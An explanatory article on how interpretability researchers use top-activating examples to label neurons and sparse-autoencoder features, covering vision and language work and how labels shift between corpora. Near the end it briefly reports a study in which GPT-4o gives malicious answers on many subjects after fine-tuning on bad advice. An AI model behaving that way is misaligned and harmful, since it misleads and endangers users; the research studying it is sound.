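# Top-activating examples: how they are used to say what a network unit means, and how they mislead

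## What top-activating examples are and how they became the usual evidence

Top-activating examples are the texts or images in a large collection to which one part of a neural network responds most strongly. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, collect them to find out what that part responds to. If the nine images that most strongly activate a neuron all show dog faces, the obvious reading is that the neuron detects dog faces. Much of the published work on what single neurons mean relies on this kind of evidence.

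### Units and their activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, computes weighted sums of them using weights set by training, and usually passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A neuron is one entry in such a list, and its activation is its value on a given input. Convolutional networks, long the standard kind for images, apply the same small filter at every position in the image. What people treat as one neuron in these networks is a channel, which is a grid of activations with one per position. Language networks read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has a separate activation at every token.

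A meaningful property may not correspond to a single neuron, so researchers also study directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. If $a$ is the vector of all activations in a layer and $v$ is a vector of weights of the same length, the direction's activation is the dot product $\langle a, v \rangle = \sum_i a_i v_i$. This can be computed for any $v$, even a random one. A neuron is the special case where one entry of $v$ is 1 and the rest are 0, which is how *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) treats it.

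Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find directions that they have reason to hope are meaningful. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained on the activations of the first. It learns to approximate each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, $a \approx \sum_j f_j d_j$. Training pushes most of the coefficients $f_j$ to zero on any given input. The coefficient $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$. In the simplest design, $f_j = \max(0, \langle a, w_j \rangle + b_j)$, so an SAE feature is a direction with a threshold below which its activation is zero.

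A "unit" here can be a neuron, channel, direction or SAE feature. People find these in different ways, but each gives a number that varies with the input, so we can sort inputs by that number.

### Sorting a corpus by one number

The top-activating examples, or top examples, for a unit $u$ are the $k$ inputs in a corpus $S$ with the largest $u(x)$, a score for how strongly the unit responds to input $x$. With $k = 1$, this is Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula, $\arg\max_{x \in S} \langle x, v \rangle$, where $x$ is the vector the network assigns to a sentence and $v$ is the unit's direction. In practice, $k is usually between five and a hundred.

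A text has one activation per token, but sorting texts requires one value per text. Researchers usually take the maximum, $u(x) = \max_t u_t(x)$, where $t$ runs over the tokens, though some take the average. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead represent the sentence by the vector at a special marker that the language model BERT puts at the start of every input. An image channel similarly has a grid of activations for each image, and *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes reducing the grid to one value with a summary function such as the mean or the maximum.

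An invented corpus of six sentences shows how much this matters. Each word is one token, and the unit's activation is zero on every word except the one in the third column.

| | Sentence | Strongest word | Maximum | Mean over words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The ferry docked at noon. | docked | 9.2 | 1.84 |
| B | Two tugs pulled the tanker to the dock. | dock | 8.7 | 1.09 |
| C | Sailors slept on the dock that summer. | dock | 8.1 | 1.16 |
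| D | Her boss docked her pay. | docked | 6.4 | 1.28 |
| E | The yacht crossed the bay. | yacht | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| F | He boiled some rice. | none | 0.0 | 0.00 |

With $k = 3$ and the maximum as the score, the top examples are A, B and C, and most people would label the unit something like "ships in port". If the score is the mean, B drops out because its one strongly activating word is averaged with seven inactive ones, and D, a sentence about wages, enters in second place. The label then looks much less reliable, although the network hasn't changed.

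### The method in vision

The idea is older than machine learning. Neurophysiologists who record from single cells have long looked for the stimulus that makes a cell fire most, as Hubel and Wiesel did in the cat's visual cortex in 1959. Later experimenters reported cells in the temporal cortex that were selective for faces or hands, and perhaps for particular people. Researchers can show an animal only a limited number of pictures in a recording session, but they can show an artificial network millions and record every unit at once.

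In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues suggested that the pattern that most excites a unit in an artificial network could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". They wrote that the simple way to find such a pattern is to search the training or test set. But they noted that nobody knows how many samples to keep or how to combine them, and that perhaps only part of an input causes the high activation, and that part is hard to identify by eye. So they constructed inputs by optimization, using networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. From nine random starting points they mostly arrived at roughly the same pattern for a given unit, and they concluded that single units can be interpreted. It is a little odd that searching real data became the standard practice, since they raised it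 mainly to introduce an alternative and their objections to it still hold.

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) made single units famous. They trained a network with a billion connections on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then tested whether any neuron had become a face detector. Their test set held 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds and recorded how accurately the best one separated faces from other images. The best neuron reached 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time, 67.0% for the best neuron in the same network before training, and 74.0% for the best of 100,000 simple linear filters. After taking these measurements, they displayed the 48 test images that activated this neuron most, next to an image built by optimization, as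 confirmation that it had learned the concept of a face. They used the same method to find neurons for cat faces and human bodies, with accuracies of about 75% and 77%.

This is good evidence, but the grid of pictures is the weaker part of it. Le and colleagues had already used labels to choose the neuron before looking at its top images, and about a third of the test set was faces, so 48 images drawn at random would have included about 17 faces. Most of the support comes from the comparisons with the untrained network and the linear filters, and from a control in which the best accuracy fell to 72.5% after they removed images with detectable faces from the training data. They also warned that the most responsive stimuli "may suffer from fitting to noise".

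Two years later, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used top-activating examples as its main exhibit. Zeiler and Fergus took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and showed the nine strongest activations for a random subset of its channels. Beside each image patch they put a projection, made by setting every other activation in the layer to zero and running the remaining one backwards through the network to the pixels. The projections answer Erhan's worry about which part of the input matters. For example, the nine patches for one channel in the fifth layer appear to have little in common, since the objects in the foreground differ, but the projections pick out the grass behind them. As a check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the images and found that a channel's activity dropped sharply when the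 square covered the region marked by the projection.

They concluded that the layers form a hierarchy, from corners and colour edges through textures to dog faces and whole keyboards. They also used the pictures to improve an earlier network, which is a stronger argument for visualizing units than any one label. After seeing flaws in its first two layers, they switched to smaller filters at a finer spacing, and the altered network classified images better.

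In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), Ross Girshick and colleagues used the sorting without the projections. They treated a single unit as if it were an object detector. They computed its activation on about 10 million image regions held out from training, sorted the regions, removed overlapping near-duplicates, and displayed the top 16. They avoided averaging because it would blur together the different kinds of image that excite one unit. Their main display shows six of 256 units. One responds to people and another to text, but one is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input, in this case dog faces and arrays of dots. Girshick and colleagues concluded that the network combines a small number of units tuned to object classes with a code for shape, texture, colour and material that is spread over many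 units. So even in 2013 the method could reveal that a unit had no single meaning, at least when both kinds of input activated it strongly enough to reach the top 16.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) began naming units at scale in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. Their network had learned to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, without labels for objects such as beds or paintings. They ran 200,000 images through it and kept the ones that activated each unit most strongly. To find the region responsible, they covered each image with a small patch in about 5,000 different places and noted where the activation changed. A unit in the last convolutional stage could in principle respond to a square 195 pixels wide, but the region that affected its activation was on average 72 pixels wide. Crowd workers then looked at the 60 strongest images for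 a unit, cropped to that region. They wrote down the common theme, marked the images that did not fit, and classified the theme as a colour, a texture, an object or another type.

For around 60% of the units in each layer, the workers judged that more than three quarters of the 60 images fitted the theme. In the later layers, many of those themes were objects, hence the paper's title. Zhou and colleagues call the share of images that fit the theme the unit's precision. It only measures how well a label fits the images that activate the unit most, so a unit labelled "lamp" could fail to respond to most lamps in the corpus and still have a precision of 100%.

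Later work from the same line of research stopped relying on top-activating examples alone. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) scored each unit of another scene network against 1,825 concepts that had been outlined in images, and used the unit's five top-activating images as illustration. The score is the area where the unit's active region and the concept's outline overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Unit 150 scored 9.0% for airplanes, which seems low given that its top five images all show airplanes. The researchers then tested the unit on ImageNet photographs of airplanes and of other things.

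### The method in language

Work on text came later and began with colouring passages rather than ranking examples. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. An LSTM reads a text in order and carries a memory forward in numbers called cells. They coloured each character of a passage according to the value of one cell. One cell started high on each new line and decayed with every character, like a counter of line length. Another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for some 230 characters, although training passed the error signal back over only 100.

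Coloured running text shows where a unit is off as well as where it is on, which a list of top examples mostly hides, but it can't be used to search a large corpus. It also leaves researchers to choose units by eye. Karpathy acknowledged this in a May 2015 blog post, reporting that about 5% of the cells had learned something interesting and interpretable, while a large portion did nothing that he could interpret.

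In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a single unit that tracked sentiment, but they and Karpathy's group had started from particular properties. In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019), Na, Choe and colleagues wanted to find each unit's concept from its top-activating examples. They studied convolutional networks for translation and text classification, and for each unit they took the ten training sentences with the highest mean activation. A parser split these sentences into phrases, words and parts of words, which became the candidate concepts. The researchers repeated each candidate until it filled a text of average length ("the ball the ball the ball"), fed that text to the network, and kept the three candidates that activated the unit most. For one unit these were "legal, law, legislative", and for another they were "sure, know, aware".

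Across all of Na and colleagues' datasets, sentences that contained a unit's concepts raised its activation more than random sentences did, and the repeated text raised it most. They concluded that units act as detectors for specific concepts. The comparison with random sentences supports this, since it draws on the whole training set and not just the top ten sentences. But the procedure can only choose among pieces of those ten sentences, so it will miss anything the unit responds to that doesn't appear in them.

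Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda, in *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, scaled this up to BERT in 2021. They ran 82 million sentences from novels, Wikipedia, tweets, film reviews and news through the model and kept the top 10,000 for each of its 9,216 neurons, again ranked by the mean over tokens. They then summarized each list with software that finds frequent patterns, and named some of the neurons in homage to the "Halle Berry neuron" of human brain research. Their Social Media neuron drew 82.2% of its sentences from a set of tweets that made up about 2% of the corpus, which is unlikely to be chance. The Noun neuron is less convincing. Its sentences average 3.8 tokens, against 18.9 in the corpus as a whole, and very short texts can more easily rank high on a mean over tokens, as sentence D showed above. Its apparent preference for nouns may come partly from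 the scoring rule and from the kind of text that is four tokens long.

From 2023 on, public viewers and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) made top examples the default way to look inside a language model. A public viewer is a website where anyone can look up a unit by number and read the snippets that activate it most, with every token coloured by activation. Neuronpedia is the best known. These pages combine Karpathy's colouring with the ranking used in vision research. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, among others, applied SAEs to language models that year. An SAE produces thousands of unlabelled features or more, and increasingly another language model writes the labels. Oikarinen and Weng describe how Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a label for each neuron from the five text excerpts that activated it most.

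### Why the method won

Top-activating examples became the usual evidence largely because collecting them takes little computation. One pass over the corpus covers every unit in the network, and the computer only has to store a running list of the top $k$ inputs for each unit, not all the activations. Oba and colleagues needed about ten hours on a server with eight graphics processors to process all 82 million sentences. They could have stopped much earlier for most neurons, since in a separate run on Wikipedia text, 96% of the list entries were final after about 2 million sentences. The exceptions were neurons that respond to a narrow range of inputs, such as one for the United States, whose lists kept changing after millions of sentences.

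The main alternatives require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A probing classifier is a small model trained to predict a property, such as the tense of a verb, from a network's activations, and a separate one must be trained for each pairing of a property with a part of the network. The airplane score above requires someone to outline airplanes by hand. Top examples need neither labels nor a hypothesis, and they can reveal a property nobody thought to look for, like the grass. Zhou and colleagues let their workers write any tag they liked for this reason.

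The examples are also real data. A person can read a sentence from Wikipedia or look at a photograph of a dog without any training in the method, whereas Oba and colleagues complain that text generated to excite a neuron is hard to interpret by looking at it. These inputs certainly produced the highest activations in the corpus, and problems arise only in what people infer from that.

### From "excites it most" to "represents"

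If the $k$ inputs in the corpus that activate a unit most share a property, people infer that the unit represents that property. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that pictures of this sort encourage people to assume that what they see is representative of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of what the network does, and that the neuron is typical of the network. Top examples provide little evidence for the last two assumptions, because they show which inputs activate a unit but not how the unit affects the rest of the network. Even a label that only describes what the unit responds to depends on four assumptions.

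Labelling a unit from its top examples assumes that the corpus is representative, because the label is about inputs in general and the list covers only $S$. The top images for the human body neuron of Le and colleagues are all black and white because their test images of bodies were black and white. If sentence D were removed from the six above, the rest would give no reason to doubt the label "ships in port". With real text, changing the corpus can drastically change what a unit seems to detect. Neuron 221 of BERT looks like a detector of questions about songs on one corpus and of dated historical events on another.

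It also assumes that the strongest responses are a fair guide to the weaker ones. In the toy corpus, the unexpected example ranks fourth, just below the three the researcher read. Oikarinen and Weng found that in an image network, the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, out of 50,000, account for about 0.25% of the neuron's total effect on the network's performance.

Sentences A, B and C all mention ships and contain the string "dock", so the list alone doesn't show which of the two drives the unit. Sentence E shows that it is "dock", because E has a ship but no "dock" and its activation is close to zero. But E is near the bottom of the ranking, where nobody looks. Many properties in real corpora occur together like this. Dogs often appear with grass, and dates often appear with past events. The more specific the top examples are, the more properties they share, and the more labels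 fit them equally well.

The last assumption is that the reader sees only patterns that are there. People are good at finding a theme in ten sentences, and a task can push them towards one. Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers name the theme of each set of images, which presupposes that each set had one. Leavitt and Morcos compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which researchers find their own biases confirmed. Na and colleagues matched one unit to "legal, law, legislative", but the five top sentences they print for it include "Animal feed must be safe for animal health", which contains none of those words. Someone who has already read the label will recognize a regulation there, but it's unclear whether anyone else would.

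## Choosing the corpus: one unit, different meanings on different texts

Top examples come only from the corpus searched, and the choice of corpus can determine what a unit seems to mean. In the best-known demonstration, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for meaningful neurons in BERT. In pilot runs on one corpus, they found a clear, consistent meaning for many neurons, but many of those meanings disappeared when they tried to confirm them on a second corpus.

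"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" takes neuron 221 in BERT's last layer as its main example, using the same network to search three sets of text. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activate the neuron most ask about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among passages from Wikipedia, they open with a date and report an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940 or the band Queen signing a new contract in 2010. Among sentences from novels, they describe a character taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket or a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

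All nine sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues print across the three lists contain a proper name, so perhaps neuron 221 responds to names. But names are so common in Wikipedia and in fiction that the pattern could easily be a coincidence. A fourth corpus might rule out names, just as the second ruled out songs.

### The experiment on BERT

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the last layer and called each number a neuron.

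| Corpus | Sentences | Some patterns that annotators found |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | nested quotation marks, school exam questions, programming |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | military conflict, population statistics, Windows 8 |
| Random sample of Wikipedia | 203,736 | age distribution, Olympic facts, school districts |
| Novels | 198,085 | quoted speech, flirtation, medieval Europe |

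Two annotators then read each set of ten sentences and recorded any property the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or just a similar length. A set held either the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten drawn at random from one corpus. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from but not which kind of set they were reading.

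| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number of sentences that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 6.80 |
| Random direction | 33 | 27 | 0 | 6 | 6.89 |
| Random draw | 29 | 4 | 14 | 11 | 5.05 |

The comparison with random draws shows that top examples contain real information and that the annotators didn't just imagine the patterns. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but in only 14% of the random ones, and the patterns in the neurons' sets covered more of the sentences.

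The random directions are more troubling, because annotators found patterns in 82% of them even though nobody trained them to detect anything. A clear pattern in the top ten therefore doesn't show that a unit is one of the network's own categories, since most random weighted combinations of neurons would have shown one too. This may be partly because the neurons Bolukbasi and colleagues studied are the coordinates of a layer's output. BERT doesn't pass each of these coordinates through a thresholding function, so there is little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than other directions in the same space. There is more reason to hope that a neuron inside a layer with such a function, or an SAE feature, is more meaningful than a random direction.

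Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, after merging descriptions that meant the same thing. This average probably comes from fewer than 25 neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues report 5, 8, 6 and 6 sets for the separate corpora, which add up to 25, so the "25 neurons" seem to be 25 pairings of a neuron with a corpus. The sample is small, but the result is still hard to reconcile with one meaning per neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the same thing happens there.

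### Why every corpus shows a pattern of its own

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the peculiarities of each corpus, the way BERT groups similar sentences, and annotators seeing patterns that aren't there.

Each corpus has peculiarities that show up in the 768 numbers BERT produces for a sentence. A simple linear classifier given only those numbers could guess with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, and a two-dimensional map of the sentences showed a separate cluster for each corpus. Quora questions and sentences from novels therefore occupy different regions of BERT's space. This explains why the top examples differ between corpora, but not why the top ten within one corpus should have anything in common.

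Bolukbasi and colleagues use what they call local semantic coherence to explain why the top-activating sentences in a corpus often resemble each other. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences that lie furthest along any direction often have vectors close together.

An invented example shows how these causes combine. Each sentence has two numbers. The first is the unit's activation, and the second represents the topic, with similar topics getting similar values. Each row of the table describes three sentences.

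| Corpus | Subject | Activations | Topic number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | songs | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 3 |
| Questions | cooking | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 |
| Encyclopedia | battles | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 6 |
| Encyclopedia | rivers | 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 8 |

The three questions that activate the unit most strongly are all about songs, and the three encyclopedia sentences that do so are all about battles. Someone who had only one of these corpora would label the unit confidently, but the label would describe only the cluster of texts that happens to activate the unit most in that corpus.

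An arbitrary direction also gives a tidy list of top examples on each corpus. Suppose we give the activation a weight of 0.6 and the topic number a weight of 0.8. The highest-scoring question is then about a song, at $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 3 = 2.94$, and the other two questions about songs come next. The highest-scoring encyclopedia sentence is about a river, at $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.52$, and the other two sentences about rivers come next.

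### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept. A global concept has a direction that leads to more and more sentences with the concept from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region that one corpus occupies. A local concept is a cluster with no direction. Sentences about mathematics might sit close together, for example, without becoming steadily more mathematical along any line.

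In the invented example, songs are at best a dataset-level concept for the unit, because they become more common at higher activations only among the questions. The topic number is a clearer case, since it rises with activation among the questions but falls in the encyclopedia.

A label such as "this neuron detects songs" is usually meant to hold for any text. To see how often such labels could be true, Bolukbasi and colleagues used single tokens as stand-ins for concepts, taking the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences of a corpus by activation, cut them into five equal groups and counted each token in each group. They called a neuron-token pair monotonic if the count rose at every step or fell at every step. Five different counts can come in 120 orders, and two of these are monotonic, so 1.7% of pairs would be monotonic by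 chance in a single corpus.

| Where the pairing has to be monotonic | Share of all pairings |
|---|---|
| One given corpus | 22.7% to 29.6% |
| Two given corpora | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three given corpora | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Most regularities in one corpus don't hold in the others. Only 6% to 8% of the pairings that are monotonic in a given corpus are monotonic in all four.

The 1.9% still points to something global, because the 1.7% is the chance rate for only one corpus. For four corpora, the chance rate would be $(1/60)^4$, or about one pairing in 13 million, and there are only about 700,000 pairings. A stricter comparison multiplies the rates found in the four corpora, which gives 0.5% if the corpora are unrelated. The observed figure is almost four times that. In most of these pairings, the direction of change also agrees. The count rises in every corpus for 0.8 of the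 1.9 percentage points and falls in every corpus for another 0.8, whereas unrelated corpora would agree only one time in eight. The test can also easily miss rare tokens, because with 100 occurrences spread over five groups, a little noise in one corpus is enough to break the sequence.

So BERT seems to have some global directions, but they don't look much like the labels people write. The quotation mark is monotonic for the most neurons, 125 of the 768, followed by "can", "is", "are" and "was". The annotators mostly wrote topics, such as military conflict or school districts. Part of the regularity may come from sentence length, since a neuron that responds to long sentences would show rising counts for nearly every common word.

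Top examples are a poor way to find even the global concepts. A sentence touches on several concepts, so ten sentences chosen for one of them may share another that is more noticeable. A direction can also combine several concepts. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a direction that mixes ten global concepts in a corpus where each sentence expresses exactly one. The top ten might then contain one sentence for each concept, and a reader would see no pattern even though the direction is meaningful.

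### How much comes from clusters, outliers and annotators

If the patterns come from local clusters, the top ten sentences should be about as close to each other as they are to their nearest neighbours in the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured both kinds of closeness as dot products between sentence vectors. They drew a histogram of each and computed a locality score from the overlap. If the two histograms have heights $p_b$ and $q_b$ in bin $b$, the score is

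$$\text{locality} = \frac{\sum_b \min(p_b, q_b)}{\sum_b \max(p_b, q_b)}$$

The score is 0 if the histograms don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. It averaged 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the rest, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0004). Directions with a pattern scored higher on average in every corpus, but the evidence is weaker in the two Wikipedia ones (p = 0.09 and 0.06).

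They conclude that the patterns arise primarily from local geometry. "Primarily" seems too strong, because both averages are close to zero, so even the lists with a clear theme are far from being a single neighbourhood. The test is also a little circular, because sentences that people find similar are likely to be close together in BERT's space however they were selected. They point out that closeness within one corpus can't distinguish a local concept from a global one. To do that, they rely on the meaning changing between corpora, which wouldn't happen with a global concept.

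A few strange sentences may explain part of the effect, but not all of it, because the illusion persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the 1% of Quora questions that lie farthest from the others, and also after they removed 10%. That 1% fills 48% of all the places in the neurons' top tens, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is in the top ten for 56 different neurons. Many lists therefore share examples, and several neurons seem to respond to nested quotation marks. The questions about songs that activate neuron 221 contain them too, so part of what looked specific to that neuron may be common to many. An easy way to check for this is to count how many other units' lists contain the same example.

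Some of the patterns came from the annotators. They disagreed about 38% of the random sets, compared with 8% of the neurons' sets and 18% of the random directions' sets. If one annotator had read each set instead of two, about a third of the random sets would have counted as having a pattern, instead of 14%. Two of the six annotators recorded fewer than 0.6 patterns per set, while one recorded 1.6. Someone who labels units alone, with no random sets mixed in, can't tell whether they find patterns more readily than other annotators do.

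### Why pooling the corpora doesn't solve the problem

The natural response is to merge the corpora and take the top ten of the whole collection. Often this will just hide the disagreement.

Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's ten highest activations in one corpus with its ten highest in another, for every pair of corpora. The two ranges overlapped in 38% of cases, which they mention as a sign that different corpora reach similar activations. But in the other 62%, all ten of the strongest sentences in one corpus had higher activations than all ten in the other, so merging the two corpora would give a top ten drawn entirely from one of them.

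The same thing happens in the invented example. The strongest questions have activations of 0.7 to 0.9 and the strongest encyclopedia sentences 0.4 to 0.6, so the top three examples in the merged corpus are the three questions about songs. The researcher has searched twice as much text and feels more certain of a label that the encyclopedia examples would have contradicted. A longer list would help here because the top six include the sentences about battles, but in a real corpus with 200,000 questions, thousands of questions might rank above the first of those sentences.

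The 62% applies to pools of two corpora. For a pool of four, we would need to know the relative positions of all four ranges. Even when two ranges overlap, nine of the ten sentences in the merged list can come from one corpus. Corpus size also affects the mix. The random Wikipedia sample is about 3.5 times as large as the set of question-answering passages, so even if activations were distributed identically in both, it would supply 78% of a merged top ten on average.

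Pooling the corpora has some merit. If songs produce an activation of 0.9 and battles only 0.6, the unit is arguably more about songs. Whether 0.6 is weak enough to ignore depends on what the rest of the network does with it, which a ranking can't show. It also depends on the type of unit. The BERT neurons mostly take values between −1 and 1, and no value means "off", so every corpus has a top ten whether or not it contains anything relevant. An SAE feature, however, is exactly zero on most inputs. If its ten strongest activations in a corpus are zero or barely above it, that corpus probably contains little that the feature responds to.

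It is better to keep a separate list for each corpus and print each example's activation beside it. The reader can then see that the themes differ and how strongly the unit responds to each.

More data from the same source is no substitute for data from other sources. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, December 2025) proposes a way to measure how much a unit's label depends on which examples happen to be in the sample. The method resamples the original dataset 100 times with replacement, relabels the unit on each new dataset, and reports how often each label comes up. The paper also proves bounds on the error. If a label's score is its accuracy, the paper's formula implies that with 10,000 images and 1,000 candidate labels, all the measured accuracies are within 0.023 of their true values with 95% probability.

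That guarantee is useful against a small sample, but it assumes that the images are random draws from the population the label is about. A resampled set of Quora questions still contains only Quora questions. In the invented example, nearly every resample of a large enough corpus of questions would give the label "songs", so the label would be rated very stable.

### One meaning, several or none

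Later papers disagree about what these results mean. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, attribute the conflict between corpora to "subtle polysemanticity". On this view, neuron 221 really responds to songs, dated events and people taking things out of their pockets, and each corpus reveals one of its meanings. *N2G* (2023) similarly warns that a neuron may represent several concepts and that the dataset limits which ones a researcher can identify. By contrast, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) interprets the results to mean that none of the concepts found in the separate datasets reflects what the neuron encodes.

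If a neuron is polysemantic, a researcher can collect labels from many corpora and join them with "or". But if the labels are side effects of where each corpus lies, joining them gives a longer description that will fail on the next corpus too. The random directions suggest that the labels are side effects, at least in BERT, because they produced patterns as often as the neurons did, and it would be strange to say that every random direction has several meanings of its own. Someone could reply that a random direction is the most polysemantic unit of all, since it mixes everything in the layer, but the word "polysemantic" doesn't explain much when it is used that broadly.

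Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two readings with an experiment on images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, they labelled 123 neurons of a scene-recognition network twice, once with each of two collections of photographs in which people had outlined the objects: ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Each neuron got the concept whose outlines best overlapped its active regions, the same kind of score that gave the airplane unit its 9.0%, rather than a label based on a list of top examples. Some labels barely changed, such as "autobus" and "bus" for neuron 386. But 60 of the 123 neurons got very different labels according to the main text, or 69 according to the supplement. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a detector of pool tables on ADE20k and of horses on Pascal.

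Ramaswamy and colleagues then checked whether these neurons were polysemantic. If neuron 239 detects both pool tables and horses, it should score well for both, which they defined as above 0.04, on at least one of the collections. Only 7 of the 69 neurons passed, and they took this as evidence that polysemanticity was not the cause. Even some of those seven have labels for things that belong in the same photograph, such as water and boat, or bed and curtain.

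A rare concept can hardly pass this check, which makes the check less decisive. Suppose a neuron is active over 100 units of area in a collection and horses cover only 3. Even if the neuron responds to every horse, its score for horses can't exceed 0.03, because the overlap is at most 3% of the area the two cover together. A concept can be much rarer in one collection than in the other. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. On ADE20k, neuron 239 scored 0.011 for horses, which could mean that it ignores them or that the collection contains very few. The experiment shows that labels in vision also depend on the corpus, but it leaves open whether the neurons have several meanings or none of these.

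They advise using a corpus that resembles the network's training data, and suggest a way to measure the resemblance. They ran the scene network on each collection and retrained only its final layer to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched them 75.7% of the time on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so neither collection covers everything the network uses to tell scenes apart, and Pascal covers less. Pascal's bedroom pictures, for instance, usually show a person or an animal lying on a bed and little else of the room.

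### Neurons tied to a word, and mixed corpora

Some units may be less exposed to the illusion. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied what they call next-token neurons in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia. The output weights of these neurons each closely match the vector for one token in the vocabulary, so an active neuron pushes the model towards predicting its token. Neo and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts through each model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. The prompts came from the Pile, a public collection of code, books, academic writing and other text.

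They give two reasons why their results may escape the illusion. One is that a next-token neuron should do the same job in any context. This is a strong point, because the evidence for the label comes from the neuron's weights and doesn't depend on any corpus. But it only supports a label for what the neuron does to the output, and what activates the neuron can still vary. For a neuron tied to the token "number", some of the strongest prompts were about chart positions ("peaked at number one") and others were about identification numbers ("passport number"). In a corpus of music journalism, the same neuron might well look like it responds only to chart positions.

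Their other reason is the variety of the Pile. For each pairing of a neuron with an earlier part of the network that activates it, they counted how many of the Pile's component datasets the top prompts came from. Each of the 50 sets of prompts came from at least two components, and the median was four. This rules out the worst outcome of pooling, a list filled by one source, but not a list with 19 prompts from one source and one from another. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in a specific kind of text.

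### SAE features and recent models

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested repeating their study on other models, on earlier layers and on single tokens. No one appears to have published a full repetition on SAE features or on a recent language model, with several corpora, blind annotators and random directions. The closest candidate is *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automatic labels for SAE features that varies the corpus, among other conditions. It reports that the choice of corpus determines which features can be scored, because some have too few activations in a given corpus, and that this introduces a small selection bias.

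Other evidence is mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found some SAE features that indicate whether a question is answerable and still work well on datasets other than the one used to find them. But *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature that responds to words for location in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai, Hebrew and other languages, a pattern that the examples available on Neuronpedia didn't show. The words may well occur in the corpus behind those examples without reaching the short list that readers see.

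In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied why GPT-4o starts giving malicious answers on many subjects after training on bad advice about one. Out of 2.1 million SAE features, they picked ten that strongly controlled this behaviour and read each feature's top examples in two corpora, WebText (web pages) and LMSYS-Chat-1M (conversations with chatbots).

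Three of the features involve sarcasm. On web text, one is most active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, another on sarcastic remarks in reported speech, and the third on sarcastic lines from fictional characters. On the chat data, all three are most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. Wang and colleagues concluded that the features have to do with acting as a sarcastic character, and called them "sarcastic persona" features.

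This disagreement is much milder than neuron 221's. The examples look different in the two corpora but share a theme, as they should if the unit has a single meaning. Reading both lists also led to a better label than either would have given alone, because the web text suggests a style of writing and the chat data suggests a response to an instruction. But these ten features are far from a random sample, since Wang and colleagues selected them for their strong effect on the model's behaviour. The readers also weren't blind, and someone who has seen sarcasm in one list will readily find it in the next.

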